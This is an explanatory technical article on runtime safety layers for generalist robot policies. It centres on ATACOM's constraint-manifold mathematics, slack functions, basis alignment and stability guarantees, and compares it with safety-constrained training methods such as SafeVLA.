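# Runtime safety layers for generalist robot policies: ATACOM and related geometric methods

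## What is a runtime safety layer, and why would a generalist robot policy need one?

A generalist robot policy, or robot foundation model, is a large learned model that controls a robot across many tasks. Many current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. Developers train them on large collections of recorded demonstrations, but this training doesn't guarantee that the motions are safe. A runtime safety layer sits between the policy and the motors. It changes the policy's actions while the robot is working to keep the robot within predefined limits, such as joint ranges or minimum distances to obstacles. ATACOM, developed mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, is a runtime safety layer that constructs safe actions from the geometry of these limits.

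### From an instruction to a motor command

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. A seven-joint Franka arm stands at a table with fruit, balls and a box on it. Two cameras beside the arm and one on the gripper supply images, and a person types "grab the strawberry and put it into the box". The policy is π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Here it outputs a joint velocity command, which is one number per joint for how fast that joint should turn.

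π0 does not produce these commands singly. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in this case 32 of them at a rate of 15 per second. A robot that plays out a whole chunk therefore moves for about two seconds on the strength of images that are getting older. Large models are slow to run, and chunks are one way to live with that.

Each action in the chunk is a nominal action, meaning the action before the safety layer modifies it. The layer combines it with the latest reading of the robot's state and sends a modified command to an ordinary joint controller, which turns it into motor effort. In the Franka set-up, the layer runs 60 times a second, so it recomputes its correction four times for every nominal action. It can run this fast because it only evaluates formulas for the robot and its limits, without running a large network.

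Some policies output Cartesian velocities, which specify how the hand should move through space but not how the joints should move. In a second experiment by the same group, Octo, an open-source generalist policy, plays air hockey by outputting the mallet's velocity in two directions across the table. Inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint motions needed for a given hand motion, converts this into joint velocities before it reaches the safety layer. The order matters because a motion that is safe for the mallet can still drive the elbow into the table. The layer in this experiment has separate height limits for the wrist and the elbow.

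### States, limits and the safe set

To correct a command, the layer needs a model of what the command will do. The state s is the list of quantities that describe the robot at one moment: for an arm, its joint angles, and often its joint speeds too. ATACOM assumes a control-affine model,

ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)u,

where u is the command. The term f(s) is how the state changes with no command at all, and G(s) gives the effect of each part of the command on each part of the state. "Affine" means that the command enters in proportion: doubling u doubles its contribution.

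For an arm that accepts joint velocities, the state is the vector of joint angles q, f is zero, and G is the identity matrix, so dq/dt = u. For an arm that accepts torques, the state must also include the joint velocities, f accounts for the arm's existing motion and gravity, and G depends on how the arm's mass is distributed in its current pose. Tölle and colleagues argue that the assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because most tasks now given to generalist policies need only the velocity version. The velocity version assumes that the joint controller delivers the requested velocity instantly, which real motors only approximate.

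Next come the limits. A constraint function assigns a number to every state: negative while there is room to spare, zero exactly at the limit, positive once the robot has broken it. For a joint whose range has midpoint q̄ and half-width Δq, Tölle and colleagues use

k(q) = ((q − q̄)/Δq)² − 1.

If the joint can turn from −2 to 2 radians, then k is −0.75 at 1 radian, 0 at 2 radians and 0.21 at 2.2 radians. For a hand that must stay above a table, k can be the lowest allowed height minus its current height.

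The safe set C contains every state in which all the constraint functions are zero or negative, or C = {s : kᵢ(s) ≤ 0 for every i}. A safety layer should ensure that a robot that starts in this set stays in it. This property, called forward invariance, means that if s(0) is in C, then s(t) is in C for all later t.

This requires checking more than the present state. A hand one centimetre above the table and moving down at one metre per second satisfies the height limit, but will break it a hundredth of a second later unless the arm can stop in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires constraints to account for future trajectories as well as the current state.

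### Why safe demonstrations are not enough

Developers mostly train generalist policies by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. The policy learns to predict what the demonstrator did from what the robot observed. If every demonstration was safe, one might expect the policy to be safe too.

A slightly wrong action can take the robot to a state that no demonstrator visited. The training data cover such states poorly, so the next action can be worse. This problem is called distribution shift. For example, in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Octo for air hockey on safe expert demonstrations only. Without a safety layer, the policy still broke the limits heavily, and its violations increased with further training.

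The training data makes this worse, because safe demonstrations record where the demonstrator went but not where the limit lies. If the hand stays five centimetres above the table in every recording, the policy cannot tell whether that distance is a safety margin or just the demonstrator's habit. To learn the difference, it would need examples that violate the limit, which Tölle and colleagues consider undesirable to collect. Deliberately crashing an arm into a table is expensive, and having someone walk within reach of a heavy industrial robot to generate training data would be unacceptably dangerous.

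More data helps, and Tölle and colleagues concede that training on safe data may be enough to produce safe behaviour in simple pick-and-place tasks. But more data only brings the policy closer to the demonstrator's behaviour, without bounding what it does in a particular case. It also seems strange to use demonstrations to teach a robot its joint limits, which are already listed in its manual. The case for a safety layer is strongest for limits like these, which someone can write down exactly, and much weaker for hazards that are hard to specify, such as a knife lying half over the edge of a kitchen counter.

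### Training safety into the policy

The alternative is to change the policy itself. The best-known attempt is *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025). It started with SPOC, a policy that had learned household tasks by imitation, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Separately from the reward, a simulator gave a penalty of 1 for each violation of a safety rule. The rules prohibited colliding with things in tight corners, hitting objects that had just gone out of view, damaging fragile things near the target, disturbing precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

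The training problem is a constrained Markov decision process. The policy π should maximise its expected total reward subject to

E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ bᵢ for every rule i,

where cᵢ is the cost, γ is a factor just below 1 that discounts later steps, and bᵢ is a budget. The expectation E runs over the episodes that the policy produces. To solve this, Zhang and colleagues put a price λ on cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Whenever the average cost exceeds the budget the price rises, and when it is below the budget the price falls. Policy updates and price updates alternate until the two settle.

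The policy was trained in simulated houses, drawing on 150,000 generated scenes, and tested in houses it had not seen: 200 for finding an object, 171 for picking one up, and 172 for doing both. The main comparisons are with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting model for task success alone, and with a variant that subtracts a fixed multiple of the safety cost from the reward.

| Task | SafeVLA: success / mean cost | FLaRe: success / mean cost | FLaRe with fixed penalty: success / mean cost |
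|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 0.865 / 1.85 | 0.822 / 12.36 | 0.750 / 4.76 |
| Pick up an object | 0.928 / 0.37 | 0.912 / 7.08 | 0.918 / 7.50 |
| Find and pick up | 0.637 / 8.08 | 0.605 / 43.36 | 0.450 / 18.19 |

The headline 83.58% reduction in cost is calculated from the sum of the three tasks' costs, so the hardest task dominates it. Still, cost fell substantially on every task, and success did not fall. The fixed penalty led to higher cost and lower success on every task, which suggests that adjusting the penalty helps.

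Training can also correct behavior that would be hard to correct with a runtime layer. The project page of *SafeVLA* shows a policy without safety training shoving a cooler along the floor, getting caught on a bathtub, scattering a set of billiard balls and repeatedly banging its arm into a drawer on its way to fetch a bowl. It then picks up the bowl, which counts as success. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with tasks that the policies could hardly ever complete. FLaRe had a mean cost of 71.68 per episode. The SafeVLA policy had a mean cost of 2.20, largely because it tended to look around for a while and then stop. A layer that corrects one action at a time could block each collision, but the policy would presumably keep trying.

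Training can use any safety rule that a simulator can check. To find precarious objects, for example, the simulator gives every object a tiny push and checks whether it moves. A layer such as ATACOM needs a smooth function k that it can evaluate at runtime, and there is no obvious function for "might fall if nudged".

This kind of training cannot supply a bound on any single movement. The first version of *SafeVLA* starts with the ideal requirement, that the total cost be zero or less in every trajectory. It then states that reinforcement learning cannot feasibly solve that problem directly, and limits the average cost instead. Zhang and colleagues set this limit above zero, at 20% of the cost that FLaRe had reached, and tried other values on the object-finding task. A limit of 10% gave a mean cost of 1.16 and a success rate of 0.822; 20% gave 1.85 and 0.865; 50% gave 5.91 and 0.868. In each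 case the policy used up most of the violations it was allowed.

Averages also depend on the test scenes. Zhang and colleagues report that their training eliminated runs with a cost above 10 and cut the worst case to 1/35 of FLaRe's. But when they changed the colours of walls, floors and doors, the mean cost on the find-and-pick-up task rose to 15.3, so some runs must have been well above 10. When they trained in plain one-room scenes without the deliberate hazards, the cost of finding objects was nearly three times as high as with the full method. The safety a policy learns is therefore partly specific to its training scenes, and it is hard to know in advance how much.

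Sources disagree about how to describe training like SafeVLA's. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes its own runtime layer, objects that such training treats safety as a soft objective, while the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) stresses that SafeVLA's constraint is part of the training problem rather than a penalty added afterward. Both descriptions are fair, because the constraint is real but applies to the average over training episodes. Once training ends, the multiplier λ is gone, the network's weights are fixed, and nothing checks the next action against a limit. By contrast, the problem that Liu and colleagues set for ATACOM requires kᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every constraint at every step of every trajectory, including those during learning.

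Newer training methods lower the average safety cost further. *SafeDojo* (2026) estimates collision risk during training with a model that predicts future video frames. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that penalising expected safety cost often leaves some violations or makes the policy too cautious. They train a separate network to detect when the robot is near an unsafe state, where the policy learns to recover instead of maximising reward. Across five benchmarks, they report 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher, but the cost remains above zero.

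Training and filtering can be used together. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that reliable operation in real settings would need external measures such as physical barriers and filtering mechanisms. Their evidence from real hardware is limited. The final version describes one pick-up task on a two-armed robot and provides videos but no success or violation rates.

### Built-in geometry and the origins of ATACOM

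An inductive bias is an assumption, built into a learning system before it sees any data, that limits what the system can do. A geometric inductive bias uses known shapes and distances, such as the lengths of the arm's links, the range of each joint, the height of the table, and the box around an obstacle. Tölle and colleagues cover the arm with imaginary spheres and require each sphere to stay clear of each box. The policy doesn't have to learn these constraints from demonstrations, and the same geometry works with any policy, but a person or a perception system has to supply it accurately.

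ATACOM, short for "Acting on the TAngent space of the COnstraint Manifold", was first developed to let robots learn without damaging themselves. A robot that learns by reinforcement tries random actions, and on real hardware a bad one can end the experiment. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2022; first presented in November 2021) used the known robot model and constraints to keep exploration within limits. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), they explain the idea with a point on a sphere, which stays on the surface if its velocity is always tangent to it. They tested the method in simulated air hockey and warned that it ensured safety at each step but not over the long term. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) adapted it for mobile robots and manipulators, and the 2024 paper by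 Liu and colleagues developed the theory further and let a real robot continue learning air hockey under the constraints. In March 2025, Tölle and colleagues applied the same mechanism to the output of Octo, a generalist policy whose training had not accounted for it, and in May they extended the work to π0.

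## How does ATACOM turn any action into a safe one?

Tölle and colleagues describe ATACOM as a function that maps the nominal action, the state and the constraint functions to a safe action. When the robot is far from every limit, the function leaves the nominal action almost unchanged. As the robot approaches a limit, the function shrinks the part of the action that points towards that limit. Liu and colleagues published the current form of the derivation in 2024.

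In a simple example, a point robot moves on a flat floor and accepts velocity commands. A wall runs along the y-axis, at x = 0. The robot must stay at negative x, so the constraint function is k = x. Ten centimetres before the wall, k is −0.1.

### From an inequality to a surface

The condition k(s) ≤ 0 is awkward for a controller because it restricts motion only at the limit itself. Ten centimetres from the wall, the robot may move in any direction. At the wall, half of the directions are forbidden. ATACOM avoids this switch by replacing the inequality with an equation. It adds a slack variable μ, a non-negative number that measures the remaining margin, and requires

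k(s) + μ = 0.

In the example, μ is the distance to the wall. If there are several constraints, each has its own slack.

The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy the equation form the constraint manifold. For the point robot, we can picture x and y on the floor and μ as the height above it. The manifold is then a flat sheet that starts at the foot of the wall and rises away from it at 45 degrees. For a round pillar, it is a cone that widens upwards from the pillar's edge.

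At every point (s, μ) on this surface, the state s is safe, because μ can't be negative and k(s) = −μ therefore implies k(s) ≤ 0. A controller that keeps (s, μ) on the surface keeps the robot safe. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), which uses the same construction for groups of robots, describes the safe set as the projection of the manifold onto the original state space. The robot loses no freedom to move within the safe set, because the surface covers the whole set and has as many dimensions as the original state space. Each constraint adds one slack dimension and one equation, which cancel out.

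To stay on the surface, the robot needs a velocity that doesn't change the value of c(s, μ) = k(s) + μ. Differentiating gives

dc/dt = J_k ds/dt + dμ/dt = 0.

Here J_k is the Jacobian of the constraints, the matrix of rates at which each constraint function changes with each state variable. For the wall it is (1, 0), because k grows one-for-one with x and doesn't depend on y. The velocities that satisfy the equation make up the tangent space. In the example, the slack falls by one centimetre per second for each centimetre per second of motion towards the wall.

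### Giving the slack its own dynamics

The equation doesn't yet restrict the robot at all. For any robot velocity, there is some dμ/dt that balances it, including one that takes μ below zero while the robot goes through the wall. Liu and colleagues close this gap by limiting how the slack can change:

dμ/dt = α(μ) u_μ.

The layer calculates the virtual command u_μ but never sends it to a motor. The function α is continuous, increases with μ, and is zero at μ = 0. When the margin is large, α is large, so a moderate u_μ can change the slack quickly. Near the limit, α is close to zero, so the same u_μ hardly changes the slack. Since the robot's motion has to match the change in the slack, the robot can't approach the limit quickly either.

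If α(μ) = βμ and u_μ never goes below −1, the slack can shrink no faster than e^(−βt). It therefore doesn't reach zero in finite time. Liu and colleagues prove this for any sufficiently smooth α of the kind described, provided that u_μ stays bounded.

In the original 2021 method, Liu and colleagues wrote the constraint as k + μ²/2 = 0 and let the slack μ take either sign. This also slows the robot near the limit, but each margin then has two slack values. A margin of two centimetres, for example, corresponds to both μ = 0.2 and μ = −0.2, and the tangent directions at those two points move the robot in opposite directions. The policy doesn't observe μ, so the same action in the same place could have opposite effects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* identified this as a cause of failures in training and replaced the square with functions that assign exactly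 one slack value to each margin. The 2024 version keeps this one-to-one match with the simpler form k + μ = 0 and uses α to slow the robot.

### Solving for the command

Substituting the control-affine model, ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)u, and the slack dynamics into dc/dt = 0 gives a linear system:

ψ + J (u, u_μ) = 0, with J = [J_k G, A(μ)] and ψ = J_k f.

The pair (u, u_μ) is the robot's command stacked on top of the virtual commands. A(μ) is a diagonal matrix with one entry αᵢ(μᵢ) for each constraint. The vector ψ is the drift, the rate at which the constraint values would change if the layer sent no command.

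With K constraints and a robot command of U numbers, there are K equations and U + K unknowns. If the system has a solution and the equations are independent, it leaves U numbers free. This is exactly how many numbers the nominal action contains, so the nominal action can fill the free places. Writing a for the nominal action, the complete controller is

(u, u_μ) = −J†ψ − λJ†c + B a.

J† is the pseudoinverse of J. Multiplying it by a desired change in the constraint values gives the smallest combined command that produces that change. The columns of the matrix B span the solutions of J(u, u_μ) = 0.

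The first term, −J†ψ, is drift compensation. If a person walks towards the robot, the margin shrinks even if the robot is standing still, and this term adds a motion to counteract this. The term is zero for a velocity-controlled robot among stationary objects, because f is zero and the objects don't move.

The contraction term, −λJ†c, brings the robot back after a violation. While the robot is safe, the layer can set μ to match the margin exactly, so c is zero and the term has no effect. Beyond the limit, no non-negative μ can balance k, so c becomes positive and the term pushes the robot back. The constant λ sets how fast it returns. With λ = 10 per second, a robot one centimetre past the limit returns at about 0.1 metres per second and slows down as the violation shrinks.

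Without disturbances, a robot that starts on the surface and follows the equations continuously would never need this correction. But real controllers hold each command for a short time, and following a straight tangent for even a hundredth of a second takes the robot slightly off a curved surface. Liu and colleagues therefore already included an error correction in 2021.

Only the tangential term, B a, depends on the policy. It converts the nominal action into a motion along the surface, which leaves c unchanged whatever the values in a. Liu, Günster and colleagues point out in their talk slides, *ATACOM*, that the state alone determines the other two terms, so a bad nominal action can't switch off the drift compensation or the correction. For generalist policies, Tölle and colleagues write the same sum as a drift action, an error-correcting action and a transformed policy action.

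### The algorithm

At each control step, the layer reads the state s and the nominal action a, and then carries out the following steps.

1. Set each slack to the current margin, μ = max(−k(s), tol). The tolerance tol is a tiny positive number, 10⁻⁶ in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.
2. Compute the Jacobian J_k, the combined matrix J = [J_k G, A(μ)] and the drift ψ. With drift clipping, which matters when obstacles move, replace any negative entry of ψ with zero.
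3. Compute a basis B of the solutions of J(u, u_μ) = 0, chosen so that it varies smoothly with the state.
4. Compute the constraint error c = k(s) + μ.
5. Compute (u, u_μ) = −J†ψ − λJ†c + B a.
6. Send u to the robot, discard u_μ, and start again with the next reading of the state.

The layer does not need to store the slack, because the first step recalculates it from the robot's state. The 2021 algorithm instead stored the slack and updated it at each time step by adding dμ/dt times the step length. Small errors could make the stored slack differ from the true margin, and the correction term had to remove the difference.

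Besides its numerical role, the tolerance keeps the robot from getting stuck at the limit. When μ is exactly 0, α is also 0, so the tangential term can't move the robot towards the limit or away from it.

### A robot approaching a wall

This example applies the formulas above to the point robot, with a nominal action of (0.5, 0.5) metres per second, diagonally towards the wall, and the slack function α(μ) = exp(10μ) − 1, with μ in metres. The speeds below are an original calculation, not results from a published experiment.

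The wall doesn't move and the robot is in the safe set, so the drift and the contraction term are both zero. Only B a remains. The combined matrix is J = (1, 0, α), where the entries refer to the x-speed, the y-speed and the virtual command. Two perpendicular unit vectors solve J(u, u_μ) = 0:

(α, 0, −1)/√(1 + α²) and (0, 1, 0).

Using them as the columns of B gives

u_x = a_x · α/√(1 + α²) and u_y = a_y.

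The layer multiplies the speed towards the wall by a factor between 0 and 1 and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged. At 10 centimetres from the wall, α is 1.72 and the factor is 0.86, so the x-speed falls from 0.5 to about 0.43 metres per second. At one centimetre, α and the factor are both about 0.105, and the x-speed is 0.05 metres per second. The y-speed is still 0.5, so a robot that set out at 45 degrees to the wall now moves at about six degrees to it.

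The same factor applies when the nominal action points away from the wall. If that action is (−0.5, 0.5), the x-velocity at one centimetre is −0.05 metres per second, a tenth of the nominal value. Backing away from one centimetre to ten takes about 0.44 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds without the layer. This slowdown doesn't make the robot safer with respect to the wall, because any motion away from it increases the margin. It happens because B scales motion toward and away from the wall by the same factor.

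Magliano, Liu and colleagues call this effect symmetric morphing in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They argue that it makes it hard for a learning robot to move away from a limit once it is near one, and they built a version that scales only motion towards the limit. How much the effect slows a robot arm with a generalist policy depends on how often the task brings the arm close to a limit. Picking up a strawberry from a table does so every time, and the hand then has to rise at reduced speed.

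### Choosing α and β

Liu and colleagues compare two slack functions:

linear, α(μ) = βμ, and exponential, α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1.

The constant β has the same role in both functions. Very close to the limit, exp(βμ) − 1 is nearly βμ, so the two functions slow the robot by almost the same amount. Further out, the exponential function grows much faster and returns control to the policy sooner. The next table applies three choices to the wall example. It gives the resulting speed towards the wall, in metres per second, when the policy commands 0.5.

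| Distance to wall | Exponential, β = 10 | Linear, β = 10 | Exponential, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 20 cm | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 10 cm | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1 cm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Magliano and colleagues note that a lower β gives a wider margin in practice, because the robot starts to slow down further away. But a lower β also distorts the robot's actions more. With β = 3, the robot has already lost a third of its speed at 20 centimetres, and it loses the same share when it tries to retreat. Under Liu and colleagues' design rule, the layer should change actions as little as possible while the robot is far from the boundary, which favours a high β and the exponential function.

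There are two reasons not to raise β without limit, and the first is numerical. If a robot is one centimetre from one wall and two metres from another, an exponential α with β = 10 gives an entry of about 0.1 for the near wall and about 485 million for the far wall. Matrices that mix such different magnitudes are ill-conditioned, which means that small rounding errors can cause large errors in the result.

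The other reason is the control rate. A high β leaves all the braking to the last few centimetres, where the correction changes quickly as the robot moves, so even a slightly outdated correction can be badly wrong. In the wall example with β = 100, the layer still allows 0.49 metres per second when the robot is two centimetres away. Holding that command for a fifteenth of a second would move the robot 3.3 centimetres, so it would hit the wall. If the layer recalculates 60 times a second, the robot slows down in time. With β = 10, recalculating 15 times a second is enough. This helps explain why the layer in the Franka set-up runs faster than the policy whose actions it corrects.

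Liu and colleagues tested the choice of α in a simple simulated task. A point robot had to reach a target in a square area without leaving the area or touching a round obstacle in the middle. It learned by soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and was penalized for its distance from the target. The researchers paired each of the two slack functions with β values of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and trained 25 robots for each combination. The layer ran at 100 steps per second.

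No robot hit the obstacle during training in any setting. Robots reached the target within the time limit in every setting except the linear function with β = 0.3, where the layer distorted the actions so much that the robots moved too cautiously. In the flat-wall calculation, that setting allows only 15% of the commanded speed half a metre from the wall. Learning went better with higher β and with the exponential function.

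The experiment therefore supports only half of the trade-off. A low β clearly reduces performance, but β = 10 performed best and caused no collisions. Liu and colleagues state that a higher β needs a higher control rate, and the geometry supports this, but they kept the rate fixed and so didn't measure at what point a high β causes problems. The robots also had a million training steps to adapt to the distorted actions. A generalist policy trained without the layer hasn't adapted to them, so any distortion directly changes what it does.

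The right β also depends on the constraint's units. If k measures distance in metres, β = 10 puts most of the slowdown in the last 10 to 20 centimetres, but if k is in centimetres, the exponential function with the same β puts it in the last few millimetres. Joint limits and distances to obstacles have different units, so a single β can be cautious for one and abrupt for the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* had proposed a slack called SoftCorner partly to make the method less sensitive to such differences.

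### Why the basis can jump

The equation J B = 0 does not determine B uniquely. In the wall example, (α, 0, −1)/√(1 + α²) is a valid column, but so is its negative, (−α, 0, 1)/√(1 + α²). With the negative, a command to approach the wall makes the robot back away from it. When there are two or more free directions, any rotation of a valid basis gives another valid basis, so there are infinitely many choices.

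All of these bases keep the robot on the surface, so they are equally safe, but they differ in how a given nominal action moves the robot. A robot that learns from scratch could adapt to a strange mapping from actions to motions if the mapping were fixed, but it could hardly learn anything if the mapping changed suddenly between nearby states. Even a fixed change would make a generalist policy fail at its task, because the policy has already learned what its actions do without the layer.

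Standard numerical routines don't prevent such changes. Two common ways to find B are QR decomposition and singular value decomposition (SVD), which factor a matrix into simpler ones. Many implementations build these factors from reflections, and the sign of a particular matrix entry determines the direction of each reflection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* explains that when this entry changes sign, a column of the basis can flip. For instance, as a robot drives around a pillar, the direction from robot to pillar rotates and the entries of J pass through zero. At such a point, a command to go left could become a command to go right from one control step to the next.

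The group tried three remedies. In 2021, they converted the basis to reduced column echelon form, a standard layout of zeros and ones that is unique for a given tangent space. This was numerically fragile and could still produce inconsistent bases. In 2022, they projected the robot's own action axes onto the tangent space, which gives a continuous basis under certain conditions, though its columns are no longer perpendicular. Projection also slows the robot more. In the wall example, it would multiply the x-speed by α²/(1 + α²), the square of the factor above, leaving about 0.005 metres per second at one centimetre instead of 0.05.

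The 2024 version uses a method that the mathematician Werner Rheinboldt published in 1988. It starts with any basis B of perpendicular unit vectors from QR or SVD, and then turns that basis until it lines up as closely as possible with a fixed reference T. Liu and colleagues choose T to be the robot's original action axes, with zeros in the slack entries. The task is to find the matrix Q that minimises

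‖(BQ)ᵀT − I‖ subject to QᵀQ = I.

The condition on Q allows only rotations and reflections, so the columns of BQ stay perpendicular and still span the tangent space. Finding Q is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a direct solution. The layer computes BᵀT, factors it by SVD as PΣRᵀ, and sets Q = PRᵀ. If the first routine has flipped a column of B, the corresponding row of BᵀT also changes sign, and Q flips the column back. In the wall example, this keeps the meaning of "towards the wall" the same.

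The result depends only on the current state. Some other techniques for smoothing a basis depend on the path the robot has taken, so the same nominal action could have different effects in the same place. Liu and colleagues plotted the bases as arrows for a robot outside a circle and for a more complicated constraint that splits the safe set into separate regions. The arrows from QR changed direction abruptly, while those from the Procrustes method turned gradually.

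When all the constraints are inequalities and every α is positive, one can also work out the result directly from these definitions. The tangential part of the robot's command is

M a, with M = (I + Σᵢ jᵢjᵢᵀ/αᵢ²)^(−1/2),

where jᵢ is the column vector of rates at which the i-th constraint changes with each part of the command. M is a symmetric matrix that multiplies each of a set of perpendicular directions by a factor between 0 and 1. It can shrink any part of the nominal action, but it never reverses one. This is the property that Tölle and colleagues need when they attach the layer to a policy without retraining it, and Magliano and colleagues make a similar assumption in their own derivation.

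Each constraint adds a term to the sum in the formula, so adding a constraint can only slow the robot further. With β = 10 and the exponential function, a point robot in the middle of a corridor 10 centimetres wide, commanded to cross at 0.5 metres per second, moves at 0.21. Without the wall behind it, the robot would move at 0.27, so that wall slows the robot even though the robot is moving away from it. Magliano and colleagues report that ATACOM can become too conservative where many constraints restrict the actions at once, which fits this calculation.

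The robot's original axes may be a poor reference for the Procrustes method when a task includes equality constraints, such as keeping a tool exactly on a surface. Some of the axes can then point straight out of the surface. On a sphere, no continuously varying basis exists. This follows from the hairy ball theorem, by which one can't comb the hair on a ball flat without leaving a tuft or a bald spot. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of reference for such cases to future work, and Magliano and colleagues consider such cases rare in robotics.

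### Moving obstacles and drift clipping

So far the wall has stood still. If it moves towards the robot at 0.2 metres per second, the margin shrinks even when the policy commands no motion. The drift ψ is then 0.2, and the first term of the controller adds an x-speed of

−0.2/(1 + α²).

With the exponential function and β = 10, the robot retreats at only 0.05 metres per second when the wall is 10 centimetres away, and at almost the full 0.2 when it is one centimetre away. At half a metre, the robot barely reacts. The slack accounts for the difference, since a robot with plenty of room can safely lose some. Magliano and colleagues likewise note that the layer has to cancel the drift completely only at the boundary. Calculating ψ requires the wall's velocity, so with real obstacles the layer depends on an estimate of it.

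The formula works poorly when the wall moves away. The drift is then −0.2, and the compensation term changes sign. At a distance of one centimetre, the term makes the robot follow the wall at almost 0.2 metres per second to keep k + μ constant. Safety doesn't require this, because the margin would have grown by itself.

Drift clipping removes the effect. Liu and colleagues replace each component of the drift with

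max(ψᵢ, 0),

so the layer compensates only for drift that reduces a margin. They illustrate the difference with an obstacle that crosses the path of a robot with a constant command. As the obstacle approaches, drift compensation pushes the robot out of the way. Once the obstacle has passed, the robot with clipping soon resumes its commanded direction, while the robot without it trails after the obstacle. Clipping doesn't speed up a retreat that the policy itself commands, because that motion goes through B, where the factor α/√(1 + α²) still applies.

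## What does ATACOM guarantee, and on what assumptions?

ATACOM's formal guarantee is a theorem that a robot starting in the safe set will stay there if certain assumptions about the robot, its surroundings and the controller hold. The theorem doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it applies to a large VLA and also to a policy that picks actions at random. Some of the assumptions are hard to meet on a real robot. The theory is in a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025.

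### Returning to the manifold and staying on it

The main theorem combines two properties. Invariance means that a robot that starts on the constraint manifold stays on it. Attraction means that a robot that starts a moderate distance off the manifold moves back towards it. To prove both, Liu and colleagues follow a single number,

V = ½cᵀc,

which is half the sum of the squared constraint errors. V is zero on the manifold and positive everywhere else. Inserting ATACOM's controller into dc/dt = ψ + J(u, u_μ) gives

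dc/dt = (ψ − JJ†ψ) − λJJ†c + JBa.

The bracket is zero whenever some command can cancel the drift, because the pseudoinverse J† then finds one. The last term is zero for every nominal action a, because JB = 0. Only the contraction term is left, so

dV/dt = −λcᵀJJ†c.

Because JJ† is a projection, this expression can't be positive, so V can't grow. If the rows of J are independent, JJ† is the identity matrix, and the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). With λ = 10 per second, a violation of one centimetre falls below one millimetre in about a quarter of a second.

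Away from the manifold, the rows of J can become linearly dependent, and V might then stop falling before it reaches zero. Liu and colleagues handle this with LaSalle's invariance principle. If trajectories can't leave a bounded region and V never increases there, every trajectory in the region approaches the largest invariant set among the states where V's rate of change is zero. They choose a region around the manifold small enough that this rate is zero only where c = 0.

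Invariance is easier to prove. If c is zero at the start, dc/dt is zero, so c stays zero and k(s) = −μ at all later times. The robot is then safe as long as μ doesn't become negative, and the slack dynamics prevent that if the virtual command u_μ stays bounded. The columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors, so B a has the same length as a, and a policy with bounded outputs can't make u_μ unbounded through the B a term.

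### Policies whose actions jump

The standard form of LaSalle's principle requires the controller's output to vary gradually with the state. A reinforcement learning policy violates this requirement because it samples its actions at random, and a generalist policy's output can also jump from one action in a chunk to the next.

Liu and colleagues therefore treat the robot as a switched system. Each nominal action defines its own differential equation, which the robot follows until the next action arrives. Since dV/dt does not depend on a, the same V works for all the equations. An invariance principle that Bacciotti and Mazzi proved for switched systems then implies the same attraction to the manifold. The principle requires a minimum time between switches, which a policy with 15 actions per second easily satisfies.

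This extension allows the policy to hold its action for a while, but the proof still assumes that the safety layer recalculates its command continuously between nominal actions.

### How far a disturbance can push the robot

So far the model has been exact. Liu and colleagues next add an error ε to it,

ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)u + ε, with ‖ε‖ < ω,

where ε can stand for an outside push or for a mismatch between the model and the robot. If the norm of the constraint Jacobian J_k is at most η_J, the same calculation as before gives

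dV/dt ≤ −λ‖c‖² + η_J ω‖c‖.

The right-hand side is negative whenever ‖c‖ is larger than η_J ω/λ. Within the region of attraction, a larger error shrinks towards this value, and a smaller one can't grow past it. Because μ is never negative, k can't exceed c, so the same number limits the violation:

violation ≤ η_J ω/λ.

This is input-to-state stability, the property that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations.

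For a constraint that measures distance in metres, the gradient norm is 1. If the robot's velocity is wrong by at most 0.02 metres per second and λ is 10 per second, the violation is at most 0.02/10 = 0.002 metres, or 2 millimetres. The correction pushes the robot back at ten times the violation per second, so at 2 millimetres it cancels the largest possible velocity error. An engineer could allow for this by moving the limit 2 millimetres inwards.

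The bound is only as accurate as the value of ω. If the layer's estimate of a person's walking speed is off by 0.5 metres per second, the same λ allows the separation to fall 5 centimetres below the required distance. The bound can also grow with the number of constraints, because η_J bounds the norm of the whole matrix J_k. Four constraints with gradients of norm 1 can give J_k a norm of 2, which doubles the bound.

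The theorem covers disturbances to the robot's motion but not errors in perception, because it assumes that the layer has the true state and constraint functions. If a camera places a table one centimetre too low, the layer will keep the hand above the wrong surface, and changing λ cannot correct this error.

The theorem also assumes that any disturbance has a known maximum, but many standard noise models, such as the Gaussian, have none. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states that a hard limit at every step can't be enforced in a stochastic environment. Its method limits the risk of a violation instead.

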